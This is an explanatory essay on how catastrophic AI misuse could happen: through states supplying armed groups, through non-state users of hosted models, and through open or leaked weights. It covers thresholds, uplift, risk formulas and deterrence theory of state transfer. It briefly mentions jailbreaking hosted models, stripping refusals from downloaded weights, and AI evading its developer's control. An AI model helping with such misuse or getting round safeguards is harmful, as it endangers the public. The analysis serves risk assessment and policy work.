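# Routes to AI-enabled catastrophic misuse: state supply, non-state groups and open-weight models

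## What are the routes, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Catastrophic misuse of AI is people's deliberate use of it to cause harm on a very large scale. Most testing in this area by AI companies and government institutes concerns biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Much of the debate is about routes, the ways a dangerous capability could reach someone who wants to use it. A hostile government could supply an armed group it favours, a group could sign up for a commercial AI service like any other customer, or anyone could download a published model and run it themselves. The routes matter because a different party controls access to each, except that nobody controls access to a model after it is published.

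Misuse differs from the other ways AI could do great damage in that a person intends the harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. A malfunction is a system failing to work as its developer or user intended, and the category includes "loss of control", where an AI system operates outside anyone's control. If an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into a hospital's network during a badly configured test, that is a malfunction. If a criminal told it to break in, that is misuse, even if the agent then did all the work by itself.

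### Where the bar sits

One definition of "very large scale" is an act of terrorism that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars' worth of damage. The computer scientist Stephen Casper gives it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center use it in their paper, a "pre-mortem" that assumes a disaster and works back to its causes. Casper says the thresholds match those in certain laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

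The figures match those in California's law, SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The wording around the figures is narrower in some places and broader in others.

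If a group used a chatbot to plan a truck bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass Casper's test. It would probably fall outside SB 53, which counts help with weapons only where the model gives expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law also covers cyberattacks and acts equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, but only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a hacker who directs the model closely may also fall outside it. SB 53 does include a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is not misuse. The law defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a smaller model could help kill thousands without triggering the definition.

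Legislators chose the figure of 50. An earlier version of the bill said "more than 100 people", according to a California State Assembly analysis. In March 1995, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a great deal of money, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. On deaths alone, one of the best-known chemical attacks by any non-state group falls well short of 50. Counting serious injuries therefore matters a lot, since a gas attack in a crowded train can hurt far more people than it kills.

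A threshold set per incident also misses harm that builds up slowly. Breaking Defense (2026) sketches a scenario in which militants use AI to translate material into Bambara and learn to operate and maintain a machine gun. They then win more fights and seize more weapons, which AI can also help them use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that AI's effect on extremist groups will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". A war that AI makes somewhat deadlier every month could kill thousands without any single attack crossing the threshold. The definition is still useful because it picks out the events for which the companies' tests and the new laws exist, and the same figures work whether the attacker is a terrorist cell or a government (Casper's wording mentions only terrorism).

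### Three labels that overlap

Comparisons of the routes often use three terms: state transfer, non-state actors and open diffusion. State transfer means a government knowingly gives a weapon, or the means to make one, to an armed group it has chosen. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* uses "non-state actors" to mean individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. Open diffusion means a capability spreads to everyone at once because a model that anyone can download has it.

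State transfer and open diffusion are ways of getting a capability, while "non-state actor" describes who then uses it, so the three can't be ranked by danger as if they were rival routes. A militia is a non-state actor whether it downloads a model, which is open diffusion, or gets the same model from a friendly government, which is state transfer. Adding "the risk from non-state actors" to "the risk from open models" therefore double-counts the militia that downloads its model.

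The labels also leave out two common ways of getting access. One is through a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. Users send requests and get answers, but they don't get a copy of the model. The provider can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, so an attacker has to trick the model into helping (known as jailbreaking), usually with cleverly worded prompts.

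An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and for practical purposes whoever has them has the model. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can still do after release: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of these to a downloaded copy, and the copy's new owner can also remove the model's refusals. There are levels of access between fully hosted and open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels in all, including hosted services that let customers train the model further for their own needs. Still, release becomes irreversible when the weights become downloadable.

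Leakage is the other means of access outside the three labels. Someone steals or copies a model, or gets it with an insider's help, without the owner deciding to release it. Stolen weights would work much like published ones, except that fewer people would have them at first and the model would probably be more capable, as closed models are on average. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights.

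Pairing each type of actor with each means of access gives sixteen combinations. Some already have reported cases, though none comes near the bar for a catastrophe. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who described using major commercial AI systems to help deploy captured weapons. According to the same article, the Houthis, the Yemeni movement backed by Iran, used the coding tool Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket. AI companies' own security analyses, cited by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. The table below marks these cases as "reported", and every other entry is an invented illustration.

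| Who attacks | Gift from a state | Hosted model | Open weights | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | An ally shares a system it has built | State-linked hackers use commercial AI in an intrusion (reported) | A military laboratory adapts a downloaded model | Spies steal a company's unreleased model |
| State-backed group | A government hands its proxy an AI system built for sabotage | The Houthis write rocket software with Claude Code (reported) | A proxy runs a downloaded model on its own machines | An officer passes on a copy behind his government's back |
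| Independent group | Empty: a group that accepts the gift is now state-backed | Boko Haram asks for help with captured weapons (reported) | A cult retrains a downloaded model | A sympathetic employee copies the weights for a militia |
| Individual | An intelligence service equips a lone recruit | A lone attacker asks a chatbot to check his plan | A lone attacker runs a model that refuses nothing | Someone finds stolen weights on a forum |

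All the reported cases sit in the hosted column. That could mean attackers prefer hosted models, which tend to be better and need no hardware. It could also be an effect of who is able to look. A provider can search its own records for misuse, and nobody keeps such records for a model on a private laptop. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models, open and closed, and CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that it found one extremist chatbot and no other evidence that terrorists or extremists used the models. I.e., evidence about open weights is scarce, and its scarcity says fairly little about how much use there is. (Casper and his co-authors expect the first major incident to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.)

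The table's rows overlap. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection of essays, argues against a simple divide between state and non-state actors because models, talent and cloud computing cross borders, and private companies often sit between state regulation and non-state use. A militia that gets half its budget from a foreign sponsor, for example, could reasonably go in either of the middle rows. The table is still useful because it separates who a group is from how it got the model, so moving a group to another row doesn't change how it got the model.

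### The government that attacks for itself

None of the three labels covers the top row, where a government uses AI for its own attack, with no armed group in between. Direct state use is the baseline for judging the other routes. Governments have laboratories, money and trained staff, so practical obstacles stop them less often than they stop small groups. State transfer counts as adding danger only if the danger goes beyond what the same government could do by itself.

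Developers already worry about misuse by states. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is much weaker than showing that the model could help, and it mainly reflects how little the available tests could settle. But it does concern governments, which are easily overlooked in discussions of terrorists and open-weight models. SB 53 covers governments only in part, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government but has no such exclusion for foreign states.

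### Compared with what?

Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they already have. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for something he could have found in a library gains very little uplift. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, which compare people who use the model for a task with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet.

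Marginal risk is the related idea for society as a whole, the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new open-weight model might give a novice a lot of uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk, because an equally capable model was already available to download.

This makes the choice of baseline very important, and Zhang notes that a shared one is often hard to establish. If each developer compares its model with the previous release, each step can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising, a problem Bengio and colleagues also raise. SB 53 sets its own baseline by excluding information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, any large general-purpose model). Under that wording, a developer can cite a textbook in its defence but not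 a rival's chatbot, which is a stricter standard than marginal risk as researchers usually define it.

### A formula for comparing routes

A simple product puts the pieces together:

*expected harm on a route = number of actors who want to attack × chance they get usable access × chance the attack then succeeds × harm if it does*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 people a year want to carry out a mass killing with help from a hosted model. One in ten gets usable access, meaning an account plus answers that the safeguards should have blocked. One in a hundred of those 20 people succeeds, so there are 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years on average. If each attack kills 500 people, the expected harm is 200 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 500 = 100 deaths a year.

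To get the marginal risk, subtract what would have happened anyway. Say those 20 people would have succeeded one time in 400 without AI. That is 0.05 attacks and 25 deaths a year, so the model added 75. (The other 180 make do with their old tools in both cases, and drop out of the subtraction.)

The word "usable" matters in the second factor because a would-be attacker can nominally have access to an assistant and still get no uplift from it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that jailbreaking an assistant may take more time than its help would save.

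Published risk models have a similar structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then asks experts how far AI would shift each factor, and samples repeatedly from their answers to get a range of totals. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine cyberattack scenarios using four factors: the number of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per attack. AI raised the estimated total risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the rise. These estimates are tentative and rest on expert judgement, but they give reason to doubt any argument about routes based on only one factor, such as how many people can download a model.

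The formula can mislead because it doesn't distinguish rare, large attacks from frequent, small ones. An expected 100 deaths a year could mean one attack that kills 500 every five years or ten attacks a year that kill ten each, and only the first is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Multiplying average access by average success also gives too low an answer, because skilled attackers are more likely both to get access and to succeed. It is better to calculate each row of the table separately. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this by tier of attacker and finds that AI draws less skilled people into elite forms of hacking. Most of them fail, so these extra attempts succeed less often than those of the experts who were there before, but total harm still rises. The paper also warns that with fully autonomous attacks, the number of attempts may come to depend more on what the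 AI can do than on how many people want to attack. The first factor is therefore less reliable for cyberattacks than for biological ones, where somebody still has to work in a laboratory.

One cannot simply add up the harm from each route, because the same militia may be able to choose between a hosted model, a downloaded one and a sponsor, and it needs only one of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out the research organisation FAR.AI's minimal standard for safeguards, found that protections vary greatly between companies, so an attacker blocked by one model's safeguards could try another model. Closing a route therefore prevents only the harm that attackers would not have caused through a different one.

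## Would a state give a catastrophic weapon to an armed group?

Before the 2003 Iraq war, the US government feared that a hostile state would secretly give terrorists a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon to use on an American city, and would escape retaliation because nobody could prove its involvement. President George W. Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Saddam Hussein could arm terrorists "without fingerprints". Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, call this fear a core justification for the invasion and note that it later became an argument for striking Iran's nuclear programme.

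US intelligence was more doubtful at the time. In October 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, wrote to the Senate that Iraq seemed for the moment to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. He added that Saddam would probably become much less restrained if he concluded that he could no longer deter an American-led invasion, and might then help Islamist terrorists as a last act of revenge. Inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq after the invasion, so the prediction went untested.

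Lieber and Press accept that the fear has some logic. Cold War deterrence rested on a promise to answer a nuclear attack with overwhelming force. Levi (2008), in *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, explains that terrorism makes this promise harder to keep because, unlike a missile, a bomb in a cargo container doesn't show where it came from, and a terrorist group offers no clear target for retaliation.

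### From the attack to the group, and from the group to its sponsor

Lieber and Press, political scientists at Georgetown and Dartmouth, argue that a leader has a reason to attack through a terrorist group only if he fears retaliation and expects to stay anonymous. If he didn't fear retaliation, he could use missiles or his own special forces. They therefore ask how likely he would be to remain anonymous.

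Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so they looked at conventional ones. Their data come from the Global Terrorism Database, an academic catalogue of attacks worldwide, and cover more than 18,000 attacks from 1998 to 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013). In *Article Review 25*, a review of the paper for the scholarly network H-Diplo, Leah (2013) writes that the researchers behind the database could name the attacker in 40 to 45 percent of cases, depending on how one codes the doubtful ones.

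The attribution rate rises with the number of deaths, which makes the overall figure less reassuring to a would-be sponsor. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives a rate of 40 percent for attacks that killed between zero and four people and 73 percent for attacks that killed more than 100. *The Sham of All Fears*, a blog post by Lieber and Press about the paper, gives a rate of 97 percent (36 of 37) for attacks that killed ten or more people on the soil of the United States or a major ally.

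They explain the pattern by arguing that when an attack does great damage to a powerful country, its government spends whatever it takes to find out who did it. It mostly uses ordinary means, such as phone intercepts, informants, tips from allies and threats. Press points out that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. Even unfriendly governments may help in order to clear their own names, as Iran and Pakistan did after those attacks.

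The second step, from the group to its sponsor, rests on reasoning rather than statistics. A leader who stakes his survival on a group's silence would choose one he has worked with for years. *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the same two authors, argues that Pakistan wouldn't entrust its future to Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran sponsors, and that Iran wouldn't entrust its own to Lashkar-e-Taiba, a jihadist group from Pakistan. But intelligence services already know about long, trusting relationships, and most sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the six states that sponsored terrorist groups when the paper appeared, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

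One coding choice in this step is debatable. The authors count Iran as a sponsor of al-Qaeda, though a reader of the blog post objected that Iran had only given some members occasional refuge. Press replied that it was a close call, and that they had deliberately coded it against their own argument. (An extra sponsor makes the list of suspects longer.)

The 97 percent figure deserves some caution. If the 37 attacks are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 percent to nearly 100. A reader asked under the post how many of the attributions depend on the group admitting its guilt, and the exchange ended without an answer. This matters because most terrorist groups want credit, while a group with a sponsor to protect would want to hide. Most importantly, the figure measures how often investigators identified the attackers, not how often they proved that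 a government had helped.

The Mumbai attacks of November 2008, in which gunmen killed 166 people, suggest that finding an armed group's state sponsor is harder than finding the group. Suspicion quickly fell on Lashkar-e-Taiba. Yet ten years later ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, still had to argue in a long study that Pakistani state actors were involved, and it gave no definite answer on how deeply. India did not retaliate militarily. A nuclear explosion would bring far more pressure to identify any sponsor, so Mumbai is weak evidence about that case.

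### What the sponsor stands to gain and lose

One can write the argument as an inequality. Transfer pays for a leader only if

*B > p × C*

where *B* is the benefit he expects from the attack, *p* is the chance that the victim traces the weapon to him and retaliates, and *C* is what the retaliation would cost him. (Lieber and Press make the argument in words.)

If a leader attacks directly, everybody knows who did it, so *p* is about 1 and the attack is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *C*. A leader for whom that is true doesn't need a proxy. A proxy appeals only to leaders for whom *p* × *C* < *B* < *C*, who want the attack enough to risk retaliation but not enough to accept certain retaliation. As *p* for a proxy attack approaches 1, this range shrinks to nothing. Lieber and Press make this point when they argue that a leader would have to be cautious enough to be deterred from a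 direct strike and reckless enough to risk his country on staying anonymous.

The chance *p* is the product of three others: that investigators trace the attack to the group, that they then trace the group to its sponsor, and that the victim then acts on the evidence. If the first is 0.97, from the data above, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.7, which are invented, then *p* is 0.97 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.54. The table shows how much difference it makes to use 0.54 instead of 0.97. The table's units are arbitrary, and 1,000 stands for the loss of the leader's regime and probably his life.

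| Situation | B | p | C | p × C | Does transfer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hostile leader, massive retaliation | 10 | 0.54 | 1,000 | 540 | No |
| The same leader, very hard to trace | 10 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | No |
| Leader who values the attack at over half his own survival | 600 | 0.54 | 1,000 | 540 | Yes |
| The same leader, almost certain tracing | 600 | 0.97 | 1,000 | 970 | No |
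| Victim would only impose mild sanctions | 10 | 0.97 | 5 | 4.85 | Yes |
| Regime about to fall anyway | 10 | 0.97 | 8 | 7.76 | Yes |

In the second row, investigators would succeed only 5 percent of the time, but the transfer is still a terrible bet because the break-even value of *p* is *B* divided by *C*, here 1 percent. The severity of retaliation is therefore the main deterrent for an ordinary hostile leader, and Lieber and Press's conclusion would hold even at attribution rates far below the ones they found. Traceability decides the outcome only for a leader with an extreme desire for the attack, as in the third and fourth rows. The last row represents Tenet's worry about Saddam, that a ruler who expects to lose everything soon has little left for anyone to threaten.

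The second row needs a caveat, because a leader is deterred by his own estimate of *p*, which may be too low. People often treat a 5 percent chance as if it were zero, and a dictator whose advisers fear him may hear that the plan is foolproof. Lieber and Press therefore want US officials to stop complaining about the gaps in their nuclear forensics (the matching of a bomb's material to the reactor or plant that made it), since such talk could tempt an enemy to take the risk. Levi also wants to strengthen the perception of American abilities, by tracing even small amounts of smuggled material and publishing the results. But he warns against overstating those abilities, because a public that believes its government can always find the culprit will press the president to hit somebody quickly. Levi is more convincing on this point, because overstating them could lead to retaliation against an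 innocent state right after an attack, which could start a war.

### Losing control of the group

Even a sponsor who is sure to stay anonymous has a reason not to hand over a catastrophic weapon. Economists call it the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has his own aims and whose actions the principal can't fully observe. Employers have this problem with salesmen, and governments have it with militias. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the paper mentions two ways a group could betray its sponsor with a nuclear weapon, by revealing where the weapon came from or by choosing a different target.

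To include this, let *r* be the chance that the group does as it was told, and *L* the loss to the sponsor if it doesn't. The condition for transfer becomes

*r × B − (1 − r) × L > p × C*

Suppose the group is 80 percent reliable, a successful attack is worth 10 to the sponsor, and a misdirected one is worth −100. The left-hand side is then 8 − 20 = −12, so the sponsor loses even if *p* is zero. Without retaliation, the group would have to be about 91 percent reliable for the plan to break even.

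The two reasons for restraint reinforce each other. Choosing an old and trusted ally raises *r* but also raises *p*, because the relationship is well known. A stranger is harder to connect to the sponsor but also harder to control. Leah notes that nuclear weapons bring a state prestige and protect its sovereignty, and asks why a sponsor would hand such power to a group when it could regulate the group's strength with limited conventional equipment. She also suggests that the group may not want the weapon if using it would get its sponsor destroyed.

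A weapon that a state sends into a proxy's war can kill people whom neither the state nor the proxy had any reason to kill. This happened with a weapon far smaller than a catastrophic one in July 2014, when a Russian Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over the part of eastern Ukraine held by Russian-backed separatists, killing all 298 people aboard. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in 2022 but assumed the crew had meant to hit a military aircraft. Nobody has publicly established who the crew were, so the mistake may have been Russia's rather than the separatists'.

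A state that gave a group a weapon might hope to escape retaliation by claiming that the group stole it or that a rogue officer handed it over. A reader raised this possibility with Press, citing the security services of Pakistan and Iran, which act partly on their own. Press responded by imagining an adviser who tells Iran's supreme leader that Hezbollah will destroy Tel Aviv and Haifa with two Iranian bombs. The adviser expects Israel and the United States to trace the bombs to Iran, but says that Iran will blame a rogue commander and that they will then think it unfair to retaliate. Press predicts that the leader would reject this argument and have the adviser hanged.

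That seems right for a deliberate plot. It is less reassuring about a real rogue officer, who decides without his leader's knowledge and may not care what happens to the leader. Press concedes this about the case where a regime collapses and a commander ends up with a bomb, but says the paper did not assess that case.

### Theft, sale and negligence

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the paper's conclusion but doubts its importance. It argues that no sane government would give a nuclear weapon to people it has no direct authority over, so the statistics confirm something fairly obvious. Theft is the more likely danger. The world held roughly 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the time, and the amount needed for a crude bomb is smaller than the rounding error in that figure. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* also distinguishes transfer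 from "leakage", but observes that terrorists can get a nuclear weapon only through a deliberate act or negligence by some state.

If negligence is the more likely cause, perhaps other states should punish it. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011), an article that dates from the mid-2000s, proposes a "negligence doctrine" under which the United States would retaliate against the state whose material terrorists used, when it can identify that state, even if the state's only fault was bad security. The doctrine targets the state because it has a capital and an army to retaliate against, whereas the terrorists may be dead or impossible to find. It is modeled on negligent entrustment, a rule in American law under which someone who gives a gun to a person he knows to be reckless is liable for the harm that follows.

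The idea had support in Washington. Levi quotes a 2007 article in which then-Senator Joe Biden wanted to hold accountable any country that "willfully" neglected to secure its nuclear material. In February 2008, the White House declared that it would hold states "fully accountable for supporting or enabling" terrorists who sought such weapons. To Levi, the word "enabling" seemed to leave room for punishing a state for an accident. Decker (2011) proposed that the response depend on the state's degree of guilt.

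Levi thinks punishing negligence would make a nuclear attack more likely. He worried most about security in Russia and Pakistan, which both had violent enemies at home. Their leaders already had to fear that a stolen bomb would be used in Moscow or Islamabad, so an American threat would give them very little extra reason to prevent theft. It would also discourage them from letting foreign experts into their storage sites, since anything the experts learned could later help trace an attack back to their countries.

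The threat of retaliation does the most harm when a leader discovers that a weapon is missing. Take another invented example, in which retaliation would mean a loss of 100 for him and the terrorists will use the weapon unless it is recovered. If he calls for foreign help, the search has a 60 percent chance of recovering the weapon, but if it fails everyone will know whose weapon it was, so his expected loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. If he keeps quiet and searches alone, he has a 30 percent chance of recovering it, and investigators have a 30 percent chance of tracing it to him after an attack, so his expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21. Keeping quiet is better for him, but it raises the chance of a nuclear attack from 40 percent to 70 percent. If the United States had promised in advance never to punish a state that reports a theft, his expected loss from reporting would fall to zero and he would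 call for help.

One could threaten to punish only governments that stay silent about a theft. Levi rejects that too, because outsiders could almost never establish whether officials knew of the theft beforehand. He would rather rule out retaliation and use ordinary leverage, such as making arms sales to Pakistan depend on its nuclear security. Cooperation can also be cheap, and *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* records that the United States spent about $7.5 million to remove and dilute enough uranium for one bomb from a research site in Yugoslavia.

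Levi makes one exception, North Korea, because he thinks it was the only nuclear state at the time whose leaders might deliberately transfer a weapon. Lieber and Press's list of suspects contains only Pakistan, because they look for states with a terrorist group of their own, while Levi looks for a state that might sell. North Korea had sold missiles and secretly helped Syria with a reactor, and Levi was not confident that there was any line it wouldn't cross "for the right price". A seller doesn't need a trusted partner or a shared enemy, so the argument that a long relationship gives the sponsor away is weaker in this case. Deterring a sale therefore depends on forensic tracing of the material and the severity of retaliation, and Levi wants to use both against North Korea.

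His recommendations for North Korea assume that investigators will almost never be able to show that a transfer was authorised. He therefore thinks the United States should threaten to retaliate whether or not it was, on the basis of very strong but imperfect evidence. The retaliation should be heavy, conventional and aimed at military targets. It should stop short of overthrowing the regime, because leaders who expected to be overthrown would have no reason to help find a second bomb. The consequences should also be milder if somebody stops the attack in time. Levi's objection about silence has less force here because he believed the United States could trace North Korean material fairly well. If the chance of tracing in the example above rises from 30 to 90 percent, the leader's expected loss from staying silent is 63, and he does better to report the theft even under threat.

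*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), published in the *American Political Science Review*, presents a game-theoretic model in which some improvements in attribution weaken deterrence, including the pursuit of too much certainty. Committing to a retaliation strategy in advance helps the defender, though the best strategy doesn't always call for harsher retaliation after every sign of guilt. Given the same uncertainty, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2007) instead recommended a deliberately ambiguous policy. This keeps the president's options open, but it doesn't give a leader whose weapon has gone missing the promise he would need before admitting the loss. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, warns that other nuclear states could misread any retaliation and escalate.

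### The weapons that states do hand over

States often supply armed groups with conventional weapons. Iran supplied rockets and missiles to Hezbollah over decades, and missiles, drones and parts to the Houthis in Yemen. It hardly hid its support for Hezbollah, whose leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said in a 2016 speech that the group's money and rockets came from Iran. Iran denied arming the Houthis, but a UN panel examined missile debris and reported in January 2018 that Iran had broken the arms embargo on Yemen by failing to prevent the supply.

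In the inequality, *p* was close to 1 in both cases, and Iran went ahead anyway. Traceability therefore can't explain why states hand over some weapons and keep others. The severity of retaliation fits the pattern much better. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States blamed militias that Iran backed. It struck the militias and sites linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards in Iraq and Syria, but did not strike Iranian territory. Donald Trump tried to increase the threat to Iran in March 2025 by declaring that he would treat every Houthi shot as one fired by Iran, but the American air campaign that spring hit Yemen.

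Sponsors of other groups have fared similarly. Fair (2013) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Pakistan's intelligence agency was responsible for many American deaths in Afghanistan, during years when Pakistan received massive American aid. Western governments responded to the shooting down of MH17 by imposing sanctions on Russia. The attack killed nearly 300 people, well above the numerical threshold for a catastrophe, so a high death toll alone doesn't bring on the kind of retaliation Lieber and Press have in mind.

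The other terms of the inequality also favour conventional arms. A militia with rockets can tie down an enemy for years, so the sponsor keeps benefiting, whereas a nuclear weapon can be used only once. The sponsor also keeps more control with conventional arms. Rockets run out and drones need spare parts, so it can punish a disobedient group by delaying the next shipment. If it hands over a single very destructive weapon, it has no later shipments to withhold.

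No government is publicly confirmed to have given an armed group a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon for an attack. Groups that used chemical weapons generally made their own, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin and the Islamic State did with mustard agent. In the nearest case, which involved no armed group, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. They said they had believed it was a television prank. The US government held North Korea responsible, which makes the attack direct state use through people who didn't know what they were carrying.

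Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, takes the historical record as evidence that states withhold catastrophic weapons from armed groups because they fear detection and retaliation. The record is consistent with that, but the absence of known transfers is hard to interpret. Few governments have had both such weapons and a group they might trust with them, and a transfer that never led to an attack could have stayed secret.

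The evidence is also weaker for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. A group can't produce weapons-grade uranium or plutonium by itself, so a nuclear explosion always implicates some state, even if the material was stolen from it. Leah notes that this assumes the material came from a government rather than from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The same inference doesn't hold for nerve agents. Japanese police found the group behind the Tokyo sarin attack within weeks, and it had no state sponsor.

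## Does that reasoning hold when the thing supplied is AI?

Lieber and Press wrote about a bomb, which a government can give away only once. A government has more ways to use AI to help an armed group. It could design a weapon with AI, build it, and hand it over. It could give the group access to a restricted model, which the developer offers only to selected customers, or a copy of a model's weights. It could give the group time on its computers, since the strongest models need expensive hardware. It could also lend the group people who already know how to run such systems.

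The reasoning is even more theoretical for AI than in the nuclear case. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) studied how armed groups gain capabilities in war zones and from the governments that back them. They found plenty of human skill spreading in these ways, but have not yet seen AI capabilities do the same.

| What the state gives | What could lead investigators back to it | Can the state take it back? |
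|---|---|---|
| A finished weapon designed with AI | Materials, parts, shipping, and the people who handled them | No |
| Access to a restricted model | Account records and network traffic | Yes, by closing the account |
| Copied weights | Contacts with the group, and the weights themselves if only one developer had them | No |
| Computing power | The data centre, its owner and its logs | Yes, by switching it off |
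| Trained operators | Anyone who talks or gets caught | Partly, by calling them home |

### The inequality with a model in place of a bomb

As before, a transfer is worthwhile only if *r × B − (1 − r) × L > p × C*, where *r* is the group's reliability, *B* is the benefit, *L* is the loss if the group disobeys, *p* is the chance of retaliation and *C* is the cost of that retaliation.

When a state supplies a model, *p* probably falls. A model file has nothing like the clues in uranium that point to the plant that produced it. Copying the file also leaves the original in place, so an inspector wouldn't find anything missing. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because investigators rely mostly on ordinary intelligence work, as Lieber and Press stress in their Belfer Center brief. A sponsor who sends weights over the internet still has to deal with the group, and those dealings leave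 traces.

A recent case illustrates such traces. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point, Crispin Smith and Michael Knights profile Mohammad Baqer al-Saadi, an alleged senior operative of the Iran-backed Iraqi militia Kata'ib Hezbollah. American prosecutors have charged him over attacks in the name of a different group. Smith and Knights pieced together his position in Iran's network from court filings, archived social media posts and interviews, all of which would still exist if Iran's help had consisted of a file.

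The weights can also be evidence. If police seize a computer with a model on it that only one developer ever had, there are very few possible sources. The sponsor can claim that somebody stole the model, which is harder to disprove for a file than for a warhead. A model that anyone can download doesn't point to a source, but the group didn't need a sponsor to get it. A sponsor's help therefore tends to be easiest to trace when it is most useful to the group.

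The expected punishment, *C*, probably falls further than *p* does. A nuclear warhead has one use, while a language model can also translate, write code and do accounts, so a government could claim that it supplied one to a friendly movement for office work. Lieber and Press thought that such doubts wouldn't protect a sponsor from retaliation. The Wilson Quarterly quotes them asking whether Israel, if Hezbollah had bombed it and it suspected Iran of contributing the weapons, would really hold back out of "lingering doubts about sponsorship". Their argument is persuasive for a bomb, but the victim of an attack involving a model would also have to decide whether the model made any difference to the attack.

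The same doubt affects *B*. A group without a nuclear weapon has no chance of a nuclear attack, so the sponsor's gift accounts for the whole result. A model only improves chances that the group already had. Let *u* be the group's chance of success unaided, *w* its chance with the gift, and *V* the value of a successful attack to the sponsor. The gift is worth (*w* − *u*) × *V*, because the sponsor would have got the rest for nothing. But the victim may retaliate after any successful attack in which it finds the gift, whether or not the gift was decisive, so the expected cost is *w* × *p* × *C*. Leaving aside the group's reliability and dividing by *w*, the transfer pays only if

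*(1 − u/w) × V > p × C*

In an invented example, the attack is worth 10 to the sponsor, *p* is 0.3, and the victim would impose sanctions costing the sponsor 20, so the right-hand side is 6. If the gift raises the group's chance of success from 1 to 5 percent, the left-hand side is 8 and the sponsor goes ahead. If the group can already reach 4 percent with a model it downloaded for free, the left-hand side is 2 and the sponsor does better to withhold its model. Better public models therefore weaken the case for a secret gift, even when tracing is unlikely and the punishment is mild. The formula assumes that a sponsor who gives nothing escapes blame. A long-standing patron of the group might face retaliation anyway, so the gift would add less to its expected losses.

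How much control a sponsor keeps over a group depends on how it supplies the model. A group with its own copy of the weights can resell them or use them against its sponsor, and the sponsor loses any advantage it had as the only owner. Giving access through the sponsor's own servers avoids this, but the sponsor then holds records of the attack's preparation and can hardly claim ignorance. A middle option, similar to supplying rockets, is to hand over the weights and promise the next version. Models go out of date quickly, so that promise could keep the group obedient.

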